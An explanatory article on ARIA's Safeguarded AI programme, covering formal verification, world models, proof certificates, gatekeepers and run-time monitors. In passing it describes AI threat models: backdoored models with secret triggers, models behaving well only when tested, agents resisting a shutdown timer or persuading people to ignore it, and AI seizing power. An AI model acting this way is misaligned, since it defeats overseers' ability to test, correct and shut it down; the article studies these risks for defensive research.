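# ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme: its theory of change and criteria for success

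## What ARIA and its Safeguarded AI programme are

Safeguarded AI is a £59m research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research in the United Kingdom. Its researchers work on mathematical methods for showing that a system, such as a computer program, a software-controlled power grid or an AI agent, will behave as its designers intend. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It has had two founding documents, from 2024 and 2026, which give different accounts of how the mathematics would make people safer.

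### How ARIA organises research

Parliament provided for ARIA in an Act of 2022, and the agency was established in January 2023 with a remit similar to that of DARPA, the American defence research agency. It funds outside teams, which it calls Creators, ranging from single researchers to large companies. It keeps no rights in the inventions it funds. *Empowering scientists to reach for the edge of the possible*, ARIA's home page, warns that many of the people it backs will miss their targets. In August 2026 its chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, reported in *Opportunity spaces* that it had 15 programmes and more than 200 funded teams.

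The largest unit of ARIA's work is the opportunity space, a broad area in which the agency thinks breakthroughs are likely. According to ARIA's *How we work*, such an area must matter greatly to society, have had too little research for its potential, and be ready for new people or ideas to make a difference. Safeguarded AI began in a space that David Dalrymple, a software engineer who uses the name "davidad", had defined the year before. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) proposes that combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs might let society have the benefits of powerful AI without the harm. It concludes that trials alone will be too unreliable a basis for certifying AI systems, because these systems may come to find and exploit situations outside all human experience. In August 2026 ARIA regrouped its opportunity spaces into seven broader ones, without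 affecting active funding, and placed the programme in a space called Trust Everything, Everywhere.

ARIA runs programmes within an opportunity space. Each programme lasts several years and pursues one large idea that needs coordinated funding and management across many institutions. It must also pass three tests, one of which is that the result is unlikely to be achieved without ARIA. Programmes consist of technical areas, each with its own objectives and calls for proposals. ARIA also gives smaller grants, called opportunity seeds, to researchers working in the same opportunity space but outside any programme.

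A single Programme Director designs the programme, chooses the teams and steers their work. The director has wide discretion, but only for a short time. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* describes three-year appointments, with a possible two-year extension, and says the limit is meant to make directors cut failing projects and put more into promising ones. Dalrymple led Safeguarded AI for almost three years. In spring 2026 he became its Technical Advisor, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, succeeded him as director.

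### Two theses

ARIA calls a programme's founding document its thesis. Dalrymple published the first version of this programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in February 2024. He bet that AI could help people build mathematical models of the world, and that a safeguard called a gatekeeper could then let an AI system act only once its safety had been proved. ARIA committed £59m over four years, starting with a £3.5m funding call, according to its announcement, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). The announcement names grid balancing and clinical trials as possible uses, and Dalrymple speaks there of aiming for assurances like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

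*Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0, by Nora Ammann, replaced that plan in May 2026. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, had improved faster than Dalrymple had expected, and early international agreement on gatekeepers looked less likely. The 2026 thesis therefore has the more general aim of making mathematical proof about software and machines fast and cheap by having large numbers of AI agents do the work. Its first application is cybersecurity.

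Each thesis contains a theory of change, the chain of steps by which a programme's planners expect its work to lead to the result they want. The phrase comes from evaluation, where officials and charities use it to plan programmes and later to judge them. *Developing a theory of change*, a set of UK government training slides from the Evaluation Task Force, lays out the chain as inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes and impacts, along with the assumptions behind it. Guidance from BetterEvaluation says that planners must explain how each change comes about and what part other people and events play in it, so a diagram with arrows from activities to hoped-for results is not enough.

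It helps to distinguish a research programme's output, uptake and benefit. Output is what the funded teams make, uptake is what companies, regulators and other researchers do with it, and benefit is the difference this makes to people's lives. Suppose a team proves that its software for controlling an electricity grid is safe. If no grid operator installs the software, the programme has produced an output but no uptake or benefit. Even if every operator installs it, the benefit is small if the failures it prevents were never likely.

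The two theses differ in their output, uptake and benefit. Under the 2024 thesis, the output was a demonstration of AI working behind a gatekeeper in a critical setting. The hoped-for uptake was a consensus that powerful AI should be released only in that way, and the benefit was a lower risk from advanced AI. Under the 2026 thesis, the output is an open-source toolkit and several systems that teams have proved correct. Uptake means that others adopt and extend the toolkit, and the benefit is a society more resilient to attacks and failures. Ammann also separates success in the narrow sense, which means credible demonstrations before the programme ends, from the most important applications, which would come later and from other people. By the end of 2027 it will be fair to judge the output, but still early to judge nearly everything else.

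### What it means to prove that a system is safe

Both theses use terms from formal verification, which a small example can introduce. Suppose a water tank has a capacity of 100 litres. Each minute, a pump either adds 10 litres or is off, and households draw between 0 and 5 litres. A controller runs the pump only when the tank contains 80 litres or less.

A world model is an explicit mathematical description, readable by people, of how the relevant part of the world can behave. (In machine learning the phrase often means something else, a neural network's learned and mostly unreadable picture of its surroundings.) For the tank, the model is one equation and two conditions:

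next level = present level + inflow − demand,

where inflow is 10 if the present level is at most 80 and 0 otherwise, and demand may be any number from 0 to 5. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not bring about. Here it might be that the level never exceeds 100 litres.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification and having a machine check the proof. The proof for the tank is short. If the level is 80 litres or less, the pump adds at most 10, so the next level is at most 90. If the level is between 80 and 90, the pump is off and the level cannot rise. A tank that starts at or below 90 litres therefore never rises above 90, so it never reaches 100.

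The proof covers every pattern of household demand that the model allows, including patterns nobody has thought of, whereas testing the controller on a thousand simulated days would have covered only those days. Dalrymple argues similarly in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that an AI system can learn to pass a set of tests without writing correct code, but has much less room to cheat when it must supply a proof that covers all cases.

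A proof certificate is evidence for a claim. It may be hard to find, but a small, trusted program called a proof checker can easily check it. The number 90 in the tank argument is a simple example. Once somebody proposes it, anyone can confirm in two lines that the level can never rise above it. Ruling out 85 is just as quick, because the pump can lift the level from 80 to 90. ARIA's *Funded projects* applies the idea to physical systems, where a certificate is an efficiently checkable argument that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification.

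Factorisation shows how much harder it can be to find an answer than to check it, which the tank example does not show because the number 90 took little effort to find. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 1,022,117. Someone who tries the prime numbers in order will fail 168 times before reaching 1,009, which gives 1,013 as the other factor. Someone who is given both numbers can check them in a minute by multiplying them on paper. For a number with many hundreds of digits, the search can be too hard for very large computers, while the multiplication still takes an instant.

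Multiplying the factors checks them regardless of who found them or how, even if they came from a known liar. This is why certificates appeal to people who want to use AI systems that they do not fully trust. Ammann's approach uses AI to search for certificates and a small checker to test them, so that a mistaken or dishonest certificate fails the check and does no damage. Some true claims have no certificate that anyone can find, so a failed search shows only that nobody has yet proved the system safe, not that it is dangerous. Ammann accepts that an ordinary proof may be out of reach for some systems, such as a neural network that controls a power grid. For these she suggests certificates that are themselves neural networks, which AI can train and a checker can still test.

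### What a proof about a physical system depends on

The tank could still overflow even though the proof about it is correct. Suppose a contractor fits a stronger pump that adds 25 litres a minute. If the controller switches it on at 80 litres and nobody is drawing water, the level reaches 105 a minute later. The proof still holds for the world model, but the model no longer describes the tank. Mathematics alone could not have revealed this, because only measurement can show whether an equation matches the pump.

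The specification can also fail by leaving out something people care about. A controller that never ran the pump would satisfy the rule about overflow, but the households would have no water. The omission is obvious with a tank, but whoever writes a specification for a hospital or an electricity market has to decide how much risk is acceptable and to whom, and reasonable people will disagree about that.

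The last of the three dependencies is the checker, which may accept a bad proof if it contains a fault. Engineers use the term trusted computing base for the parts of a system that must be correct for a proof about it to be meaningful, and they try to keep those parts few and short enough for people to inspect closely. The checker is the most tractable of the three dependencies because one well-made checker can serve many proofs, whereas each new system needs its own model and specification. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people's work will shift to examining the specification and the assumptions around it. She also wants monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model while a system runs. On the tank, such a monitor would have detected the new pump within a minute.

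Engineers can rarely prove that a real system will never cause harm. Suppose that on any day the pump's switch has at most a one-in-a-million chance of sticking in the on position, and that nothing else can make the tank overflow. The chance of an overflow within a year is then at most 365 in a million, or about 1 in 2,700. A proved upper limit like this on the probability of harm is called a quantitative safety guarantee, and it is valid if the world model is right. The model now gives household demand a range with no probabilities, and it gives the switch a probability of sticking. Ammann wants the programme's modelling languages to handle both kinds of uncertainty, because real systems include some events whose probability engineers can estimate and some quantities they can only bound.

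The tank is also a small cyber-physical system, which is a system where software steers or responds to physical processes. Power grids, medical devices and supply chains are other examples. Proofs about pure software are easier because a program is already a precise object that a model can match closely, but they still rest on assumptions about the machine that runs the program.

### The technical areas and their two numberings

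The programme began with three technical areas (TAs). ARIA later cancelled the one for machine learning, and in 2026 it renumbered the rest, so "TA2" means different things in documents from before and after the change. The aims in the table paraphrase ARIA's programme page as of May 2024.

| Number and name in the 2024 thesis | Aim in 2024 | In the 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| TA1 Scaffolding | Build a language and platform for keeping world models and specifications and for checking proof certificates | TA1 Tooling |
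| TA2 Machine Learning | Use frontier AI to help experts build mathematical models, and to train autonomous systems | Cancelled |
| TA3 Applications | Put an AI system to work behind a gatekeeper in a critical cyber-physical setting | TA2 Applications |

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's current web page, uses "TA2" in both senses. It reports a decision to move effort away from TA2, meaning Machine Learning, and presents eight new projects under TA2, meaning Applications. The parts of TA1 have kept their numbers throughout. TA1.1 (Theory) covers the mathematical languages in which people write models and specifications, and TA1.2 (Infrastructure) covers the software that stores them and checks proofs at scale. TA1.3 covers how people direct and audit the work of AI agents. TA1.4 (Sociotechnical Integration) addresses who decides which risks are acceptable and how the people affected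 have a say, which is the question that the tank's specification raised.

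## The idea before the programme, 2022 to 2023

Much of the 2024 thesis comes from two posts Dalrymple wrote in December 2022, when he was a research fellow in AI safety at Oxford. He had been a senior software engineer at Twitter and co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, according to The Gradient's *Davidad Dalrymple* (2024).

In *AI Neorealism* he listed ways AI could cause a catastrophe from which humanity would never recover. People might misuse it, or an AI system might take power by force. AI systems might also acquire nearly all the means of production through ordinary trade, persuade people to adopt alien goals, or give armies a reason to strike first. He thought that larger neural networks might behave quite differently from present ones, so he wanted a plan that would be safe in nearly the worst case.

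He then asked how to build an AI system that would help people "ethically end the acute risk period" without creating worse risks of its own. The acute risk period is the time when somebody might build AI that causes such a catastrophe. He did not ask how to give AI good values, because he expected powerful AI to arrive before anyone had solved that problem.

### How the architecture was meant to work

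Dalrymple published his answer under his online name, davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The term "open agency" comes from the Oxford researcher Eric Drexler. He argues in *The Open Agency Model* that people should entrust large tasks to open agencies, which combine human guidance with planning and work by AI systems, rather than to one opaque agent. Dalrymple's post is dense, and most readers know the plan from a longer explanation that he proofread, *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023) by Kolly and Segerie. The plan has four steps.

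The work begins by describing the world and what people want from it. AI systems close to human ability read the scientific literature and turn it into a formal world model. People review every change, much as programmers review each other's code, and software records who approved what and where experts disagree. Other AI systems, called elicitors, help people state their wishes in the model's language. Some elicitors look for imagined futures that satisfy every rule written so far but that people would hate. For the water tank, such an elicitor might have found the controller that never runs the pump.

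Developers then train a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and error inside the world model. A model checker, a program that works through the possible behaviours of a model, tries to prove limits on how badly the policy can perform. Very capable AI speeds up the search for a proof by guessing which line of proof to try next. As with proof certificates, a bad guess does no damage. Several acceptable policies may favour different people, so a bargaining algorithm works out how each party would fare under each one and selects a compromise.

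Before anyone uses the policy, a red team attacks it, researchers try to understand its inner workings, and the parties decide together whether to go ahead. The policy then directs narrower AI systems that do small tasks. The policy and the narrower systems all run for a limited time, perhaps a week for the policy and a minute for a narrower system. If people dislike the result, they can delete the policy and start again.

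The world model would be a large family of models, because nobody can put a probability on everything. Dalrymple proposed to use credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions. Suppose experts disagree on whether the chance of a drought is 2% or 10%, and a policy would lead to a water shortage in half of all droughts. Averaging the two opinions gives a 3% chance of a shortage. With a credal set, the checker can guarantee only that the chance is at most 5%, the worst figure in the range. Dalrymple hoped to make the set wide enough to contain something close to reality, but narrow enough that useful policies could still pass. He relied on a branch of this mathematics called infra-Bayesianism.

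### The hypotheses behind the plan

Dalrymple named four claims that had to be true for the plan to work. He found them all plausible and argued that if any were false, people would notice before deployment, so the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This argument is convincing when the failure is a missing proof, but less so when the world model contains an unnoticed error, like the tank's stronger pump, because people would then deploy the policy.

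#### Scientific Sufficiency

This hypothesis is that people can train a world model that is both accurate enough to help end the acute risk period and fully understandable to a group of humans, in the way that existing science is. Kolly and Segerie add that the model must take little enough compute to run that a policy can be trained in it. The hypothesis would be false if every sufficiently accurate model were too large to understand or too slow to use.

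Some critics thought this was already clear. Kolly and Segerie had written that the model need only cover quantum chemistry and the levels above it. A commenter on *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* with years of experience in quantum chemistry simulations answered that simulating a cube of material one nanometre across can take days on hundreds of processor cores. Kolly and Segerie's reasoning partly answers this, because a policy that passes the check will avoid actions whose results the model cannot bound, so the model need not cover all of physics. Avoiding those actions protects people from harm but may leave the policy unable to do much. Another commenter doubted that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory in this way, and thought that an AI system must manage at least that to be useful. They also found it very implausible that the model would be as easy to build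 as the Large Hadron Collider, whereas Dalrymple had expected the model to cost less than the collider.

There is also an old objection that a proof about a model establishes nothing about the world. Dalrymple himself once raised it against the computer scientist Stuart Russell's plans for provably beneficial AI. He later thought that people could build good enough models, though probably only with credal sets.

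Dalrymple narrowed the hypothesis in the 2024 thesis. He now wanted AI and human experts to model only the aspects of the world that matter to a given task, such as balancing a power grid. He also restricted early applications to subjects that scientists already understand in outline and can measure. Defending humanity against rogue AI became an eventual application, and the programme did not have to show that this was possible.

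#### Deontic Sufficiency

"Deontic" means concerned with what is required or permitted. The hypothesis is that people can find a set of understandable features of possible futures, each scoring zero when all is well and less than zero when something goes wrong. It also holds that humanity will very probably survive if every score stays near zero, and that keeping the scores there is feasible. Kolly and Segerie report Dalrymple's analogy that you can protect your hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels, even if you know nothing about music.

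He expected many of the features to describe boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and its surroundings, which an AI system must not cross. The rules would then cover violence and pandemics but not cancer, which develops inside the boundary. A proposed set of features would be inadequate if someone could imagine even one catastrophic future that scored well on all of them. Refuting the hypothesis itself would require showing that every adequate set is too complicated to understand or too strict to satisfy.

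One critic asked why anyone should write a formal specification, since people judge outcomes informally and struggle to read even a few hundred lines of formal text. Dalrymple replied that informal judgement is inconsistent, and that laws, which also set limits in increasingly formal terms, have done much to reduce harm. He wanted to formalise only a condition strong enough to rule out the worst outcomes, not everything that people value.

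Mass persuasion is a harder case. A commenter on Dalrymple (2023), *A list of core AI safety problems*, objected that nobody can specify "no harmful persuasion" without first settling what people really value. Dalrymple answered that the rules would penalise a policy for moving the world away from the course it would have taken without powerful AI. He added that the model would treat human behaviour as highly uncertain, so the safest way to satisfy the rules would be to leave people alone. The commenter asked how to define distance from that course, given that almost everything an AI system does has side effects. Nobody in the discussion supplied a definition.

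Another commenter objected to Dalrymple's bargaining proposal, which would consider only changes that leave nobody worse off than they would be without superintelligence. Suppose two fanatics each regard any improvement in a heretic's life as an evil, and everyone is a heretic to at least one of them. Then every change that helps anyone makes a fanatic worse off by their own standards, and the bargainers have nothing to choose from. The example is extreme, but it shows that somebody must decide, before the algorithm runs, whose preferences count.

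Under the 2024 thesis, people affected by each application would agree on acceptable risks, and experts would write a specification for that application rather than use a universal list of features. The thesis keeps one idea from 2022, which is to count only harm that would not have happened if the AI system had done nothing.

#### Model-Checking Feasibility

Dalrymple's plan also depended on the hypothesis that proofs would become practical. Developers would have to be able to train policies for which a trustworthy checker could prove useful limits, and do so soon enough that a sufficiently strong coalition would gain by switching to the method. Kolly and Segerie point out that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022. For AI agents that learn by trial and error, however, verification still worked only in simple environments. Limits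 that stay too loose to justify deployment, however much computing power is used, would be evidence against the hypothesis.

A commenter on the 2023 list thought this unavoidable because a model of the world has too many possible states to examine, so the checker would have to group them and lose precision. Dalrymple agreed that computing time trades off against precision. But he said that a guarantee computed from groups can still be true, and that if it is too weak, the policy never leaves its secure environment. He did not expect existing methods to scale well and was counting on AI to find cleverer proofs.

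The 2024 programme kept this hypothesis almost unchanged. Its Machine Learning area was to train AI systems both to find proof certificates and to produce policies that certificates could cover.

#### Time-Bounded Optimization

Dalrymple was most confident of the claim that developers can train capable agents that will not try to secure lasting influence. Developers would train the agents with a shutdown timer, so that they earn no reward for anything that happens after a set time and lose reward if they fail to stop. Experiments would refute the claim if agents trained this way still acted to extend their influence beyond the time limit.

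A commenter asked what would stop an AI system from persuading people to disregard the timer. Dalrymple replied that it would have no reason to, unless training had accidentally given it another goal, and that formal verification was meant to rule this out. Confidence in the timer therefore depends partly on the model-checking hypothesis, which is much less certain. Version 1.1 of the 2024 thesis does not include the timer.

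### Could it be ready in time?

Other objections concerned the plan as a whole. In his post, Dalrymple considered the criticism, associated with the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, that such plans avoid the central problem of alignment. He agreed that his plan does so if the central problem is building a system that humanity could happily defer to forever. He saw the plan as a compromise to gain time, and thought something more ambitious would have to follow.

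Kolly and Segerie thought the delay might be a decisive drawback. The leading companies would have to stop building larger models for at least a year, and the AI needed to write the world model might be close to dangerous. In their roadmap, much of it Dalrymple's own work, small experiments would start in the third quarter of 2023, companies would make formal commitments by 2028 at the latest, and an international consortium would follow by 2029. As in the 2024 thesis, technical results were expected to build enough credibility for rivals to agree on a safer path.

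When a reader complained in August 2023 that some of the mathematics was unfinished, Dalrymple called the complaint basically correct. He described the architecture as a research agenda and gave it about a 30% chance of working in time. He said he would love humanity to have a more feasible plan.

The roadmap included a toy version of the system based on the video game Super Mario, followed by an application to electricity grids. Nearly two years later, someone who had co-written *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* wrote that the toy version had still not appeared, and called the lack of prototypes the main reason not to recommend such plans to policymakers. Another commenter, who had studied infra-Bayesianism for half a year, could not work out what an infra-Bayesian Super Mario would be, and neither could Vanessa Kosoy, who co-developed the theory. A small working example would have shown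 outsiders what the plan was, though not that it would scale.

### The opportunity space document

By November 2023 Dalrymple was at ARIA, where he made a broader and more cautious case in *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (Dalrymple, 2023). The document states three beliefs, each with a conclusion about what to do. ARIA later renamed it *Mathematics for Safe AI*.

He believed that future AI systems would be powerful enough to transform or threaten civilisation worldwide, and that society would therefore need new technologies to certify that AI systems acting in the physical world bring the intended benefits and avoid harm. As evidence, he cited public warnings from AI researchers and chief executives. These warnings show that informed people took the danger seriously, but they do not establish how large it is.

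Dalrymple's second belief, that testing alone will not be enough, led him to conclude that proof deserves more attention. He illustrated the limits of testing with two games of Go. In one, AlphaGo shocked professionals with a move of unprecedented inventiveness against the former world champion Lee Sedol. In the other, the strong amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a system thought to be even stronger than AlphaGo, because it failed to detect that he was about to capture a ring of its stones. The defeat is good evidence that impressive results can hide a serious weakness, but it does not show that proof could have ruled one out.

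The remaining belief resembles Scientific Sufficiency. Dalrymple wrote that it will eventually be possible to build auditable mathematical models that cover everything, physical and social, on which human flourishing depends, and that researchers should therefore start now. This belief is more ambitious than the 2022 hypothesis because the models must be comprehensive, but it sets no deadline. According to ARIA's record of the document, its beliefs still hold after the reorganisation of August 2026, though a belief about what will "eventually" be possible is hard to contradict within three years.

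Dalrymple wanted ARIA to fill a gap between AI research and formal verification. Fewer than 0.4% of papers at the top AI conferences mentioned proof or similar methods. The number that did had risen from about 3 in 2018 to 30 in 2023, when more than 1,000 papers dealt with large language models. The major AI companies were working on safety, but their approaches did not aim at anything like a proof. The newest language models had made some of the work in this gap feasible for the first time, and verification was starting to become possible for networks with more than 100 million parameters. The conference figures probably understate the amount of research, because verification specialists also publish at their own conferences, but they support his narrower point that the people building AI were paying very little attention to proof.

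Dalrymple also conceded that verifying a fully general AI system may be impossible. He proposed using such a system to write specifications and then find solutions that people could certify. The 2024 gatekeeper is based on the same division of labour.

### The workshop of December 2023

That August, Dalrymple had told his critics that the hard part, and the one to work on first, was a common framework for world models. The programme's first workshop took up that problem in December. An appendix to the thesis lists five questions that Dalrymple prepared beforehand and seven from the participants.

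The prepared questions asked for:

- a way to store models that keeps track of changes, including changes to the categories in which people record their knowledge;
- a common basis for the many diagram languages that mathematicians use to describe systems built from parts;
- a general theory of systems that combine smooth change, sudden jumps and chance;
- a method of proving limits on probabilities when the proof uses approximations with known errors;
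- a single treatment of three kinds of ignorance, namely known probabilities, possibilities without probabilities, and processes that may never finish.

Several of the participants' questions took these further. One was how to represent conflicting versions of a model, as when two experts edit the same part. Another concerned the three kinds of ignorance. In the existing mathematics, the result can depend on the order in which a program makes two unrelated uncertain choices. This is very inconvenient for programmers, and the participants wanted a version in which the order doesn't matter. They also asked for a general method for translating between diagram languages, and for a way to describe systems and their specifications together so that experts could easily combine different modelling languages.

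The other questions were about proof. Participants asked which logic best suits reasoning about programs that involve chance. They also wanted to use diagrams to express certificates that divide a problem into cases and set a limit for each, as the tank proof did for levels below and above 80 litres.

The question with the clearest practical stakes was whether safety proofs for the parts of a system can be combined into a proof for the whole. Suppose that two water tanks share a pipe, and that each is safe as long as the other sends it no more than 5 litres a minute. If the two proofs can be combined, an engineer who adds a third tank need only prove that tank safe and check its connections. Otherwise, the engineer must prove the whole system safe again after every addition, and a proof for a system as large as a national grid may never be practical.

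## The 2024 thesis: model the world, then check a proof

### Why tests were not enough

In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple argued that the tests AI companies run on their frontier models before release cannot establish that a model is safe. He focused on two kinds of test, evaluations and red-teaming. In an evaluation, testers ask the model a fixed set of questions, randomly sample its answers and estimate how often it behaves unsafely. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the most unsafe behaviour they can, and the company releases the model if they find no problem.

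Either method can show that a model has a fault, but a clean result is weak evidence that it has none. Users may phrase a request in a way that none of the test questions covered. They may also build the model into a program that calls it repeatedly and feeds its answers back to it, and testers can try only a few such programs. A red team is more inventive than a fixed list of questions, but it works slowly and cannot try everything either.

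Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways round its safety measures within a day of its release. They also describe two faults that testers would be especially likely to miss. Somebody may have hidden a backdoor that changes a model's behaviour in response to a secret signal, and cryptography can make such a backdoor extremely hard to find. An AI system may also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

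Extensive testing can still support a numerical limit on risk. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver, and conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. This is a little generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one. The usual 95% limit would be about three failures per million miles. More importantly, any such limit holds only while conditions stay the same. Human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, and the failure rate over the first million miles would then be a poor estimate of the rate over the next million.

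Dalrymple wanted a different condition for release. Let U be 1 if the AI system's behaviour is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The expected value of U, written E[U], is then the probability of unsafe behaviour. In this notation, the two conditions are:

| Evaluation | Safety guarantee |
|---|---|
| E[U(answer to a question from Q)] ≤ p% | ∀C ∈ I: E[U(trajectory from C)] ≤ p% |

In both formulas, p is the highest percentage that people are willing to accept. Q is the finite set of test questions. C is one possible starting condition of the place where the system will work, such as a power grid on a frosty evening with one line out of service. I is the set of all plausible starting conditions, which may be infinite, and "∀C ∈ I" means "for every C in I". A trajectory is everything that follows, including both what happens in the world and what the AI system writes.

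An average can also hide a rare disaster, even when testers have tried every case. Suppose a system is safe in 999 of 1,000 starting conditions but always causes harm in the last. Its average risk is 0.1%, so it passes an evaluation that limits average risk to 1%. It fails the condition on the right, because that limit must hold in each case. This matters most when someone wants to cause harm, since they will look for the one bad case.

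Nobody can test an infinite family one case at a time, so the condition on the right requires reasoning about a mathematical model. Dalrymple planned to take AI's abilities from frontier models and the assurance from proof, rather than build AI out of formal logic. In TNW's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024), he warned that relying too heavily on such academic methods would mean recreating those abilities from scratch.

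### The gatekeeper workflow

The gatekeeper is a workflow that starts with engineers training copies of a pretrained frontier model for different jobs. In Dalrymple's design, the copies that help people describe the world are limited to roughly human ability, while those that search for proofs or control the application may be far more capable than any person. This makes sense because a small program can catch a mistake in a superhuman proof, but only people and measurements can catch a mistake in a description of the world.

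#### Writing the world model

AI assistants read scientific papers, spreadsheets, engineering drawings and charts. They also clean up the data and propose equations, which scientists and engineers discuss with the assistants. As in the 2022 plan, people review each change before it becomes part of the model.

Dalrymple wanted AI to do much of the modelling because the world is too complicated for people to describe by hand. He cited *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that researchers should build AI systems with methods for discovering the world's complexity, rather than with their own ideas about what the world contains. The programme would therefore design a modelling language that didn't fix in advance what kinds of things a model could contain. An epidemiologist and a grid engineer could both use it and connect their models to show how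 a lockdown changes the demand for electricity.

People must audit the model because every later step treats it as true. If an AI assistant left out a danger, by mistake or on purpose, the checker would still accept a valid proof based on the flawed model. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the same reason for not fully automating the work. She wants narrow AI systems that are fluent in the modelling language to assist human experts, who could still inspect the whole model. How much people can carefully read therefore limits the size of a trustworthy model, however fast AI writes.

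#### Setting the specification

The people an application would affect discuss its risks and benefits, and another fine-tuned model helps turn their conclusions into a draft quantitative specification. The specification covers success at the task as well as safety, and includes the family I of starting conditions for which the guarantee must hold. People also make the final decision on whether to deploy the system.

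#### Searching for a proof and training the controller

AI then searches for a proof certificate. The claim to be proved is typically that if condition A holds at one time, the probability of event B at a later time lies between two stated limits. For a power grid, it might be that if the frequency is normal at noon, the chance of a blackout by one o'clock is at most 1 in 100,000. Mathematicians have invented many kinds of certificate for such claims, and Dalrymple wanted the programme's language to accept as many as possible, so that an AI system could use whichever worked.

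Proving anything about an ordinary neural network is very hard, so developers train the controller to be easier to verify. They can remove connections it does not need, or train a smaller network to imitate it. When the verifier finds a situation in which the controller would break the specification, they can add that situation to the training data. They can also block unsafe actions during training, so the controller never learns to rely on them. Developers alternate between training and searching for a proof until they find one or give up.

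#### Checking the certificate

The proof checker accepts or rejects the certificate. If it rejects the certificate, it returns an error message or an example of what went wrong, and the AI system can try again. The checker can be small enough for people to prove it correct. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough, so nobody has to understand the controller or even the proof.

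A complete proof may be out of reach for some systems, and Dalrymple also allowed weaker guarantees in a later revision of the thesis. One kind comes from a program whose estimate of the probability of harm is certain to approach the right answer if it runs for long enough, though nobody may know how close the estimate is at any given point. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* grades verifiers from 0 to 10 and reserves the term "strong guarantees" for levels 8 and above, where the verifier either limits the remaining error or proves a bound outright. The revised programme aimed for levels 7 to 9, so a team could have met its objective at level 7 without a strong guarantee.

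#### Watching for departures from the model

After deployment, a run-time monitor compares incoming data with the world model, and especially with the assumptions that the proof uses. If the data don't fit, a backup controller takes over. The backup may perform worse, but developers can prove that it is safe in a wider range of situations. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching the system off is not always safe, because a self-driving car on a motorway still needs something to steer it.

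In one design that Dalrymple considered, the verifier checks, before the main controller takes each action, whether the backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If it could, the action goes ahead. If it couldn't, or if the verifier runs out of time, the backup takes over at once, which is safe because the previous check showed that it can recover from the present position. Ammann adds that a proof about the main controller then needs to cover only the next couple of steps, which makes it much easier to find.

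### What the sample specification counts as harm

Dalrymple gave an example of a specification for an AI controller. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

P(there is a person v such that Harmed(v, AI acts, ω) and not Harmed(v, AI does nothing, ω)) < 1/10,000

Each ω is one possible outcome of everything uncertain, including the weather, equipment faults and other people's choices. For each ω, the world model works out two futures, one in which the AI controller acts and one in which it does nothing, with ω the same in both. The specification requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that at least one person comes to harm in the first future but not in the second.

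Suppose a patient depends on electrically powered equipment at home, and a month on the power grid could go in a million equally likely ways. If the AI system does nothing, blackouts harm the patient in 2,000 of them. With controller A, blackouts harm the patient in 500, including 450 in which the patient would have been harmed anyway. Only the other 50 count towards the limit of 100 in a million, so controller A passes.

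Controller B does better overall, with harm in only 250 cases. But in 150 of these, the patient would have been unharmed if the AI system had done nothing. Controller B therefore fails the specification, which forbids causing new harm, however much other harm is prevented. Doctors and engineers often follow a rule like this, but the patient might reasonably prefer controller B, so people have to decide whether to adopt the rule before anyone looks for a proof.

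Doing nothing is also not always a sensible baseline. If an autopilot does nothing, the aircraft may crash. Measured against that outcome, a crash that the autopilot causes would not count, because the passengers come to harm either way. A better baseline for such a system is a competent pilot or the existing controls. The specification must also require success at the task, because otherwise an AI controller that never acts would always pass. Finally, a limit on probability must state the period it covers. If the sample limit applies to one month, the yearly risk could be almost 12 in 10,000.

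The formula does not define "harmed". In an appendix to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a definition based on a default, which is how well off a person would normally expect to be. An event harms someone if it leaves them below the default and an alternative event would have left them better off. A neighbour who gives you £50 but could have given you £100 has not harmed you, because you are not below the default of receiving nothing. Somebody must still choose a default for each situation, and the paper describes using the definition in a complex world model as "to put it mildly, a challenge".

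### Unknowns without probabilities

The sample specification assumes that every uncertain event has a probability. Engineers can often estimate one from records, such as when a component has failed 12 times in a million hours. But they have no such records for predicting what an attacker will try next year, or how households will behave under a new kind of tariff. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risks with known odds.

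Treating all possibilities as equally likely can give different answers depending on how one describes them. Suppose we know only that a buried pipe is between 1 and 3 centimetres wide. If all widths are equally likely, the chance that the pipe is narrower than 2 centimetres is 50%. But an engineer who cares about flow might treat all cross-sectional areas as equally likely. Area grows with the square of the width, so the relative areas run from 1 to 9, and a width of 2 centimetres corresponds to 4. The chance is then 3 in 8, or 37.5%, even though the engineer knows nothing more about the pipe. Dalrymple explains in the thesis's appendix that, more generally, many sets of possibilities do not come with a natural probability distribution.

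The alternative is to leave such an unknown as a range and prove that the limit holds throughout it. Ammann gives the example of a model that specifies only that a temperature is below 50 degrees, which can be correct without giving the exact value. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way, by listing a set of things a person might do and requiring the proof to cover all of them.

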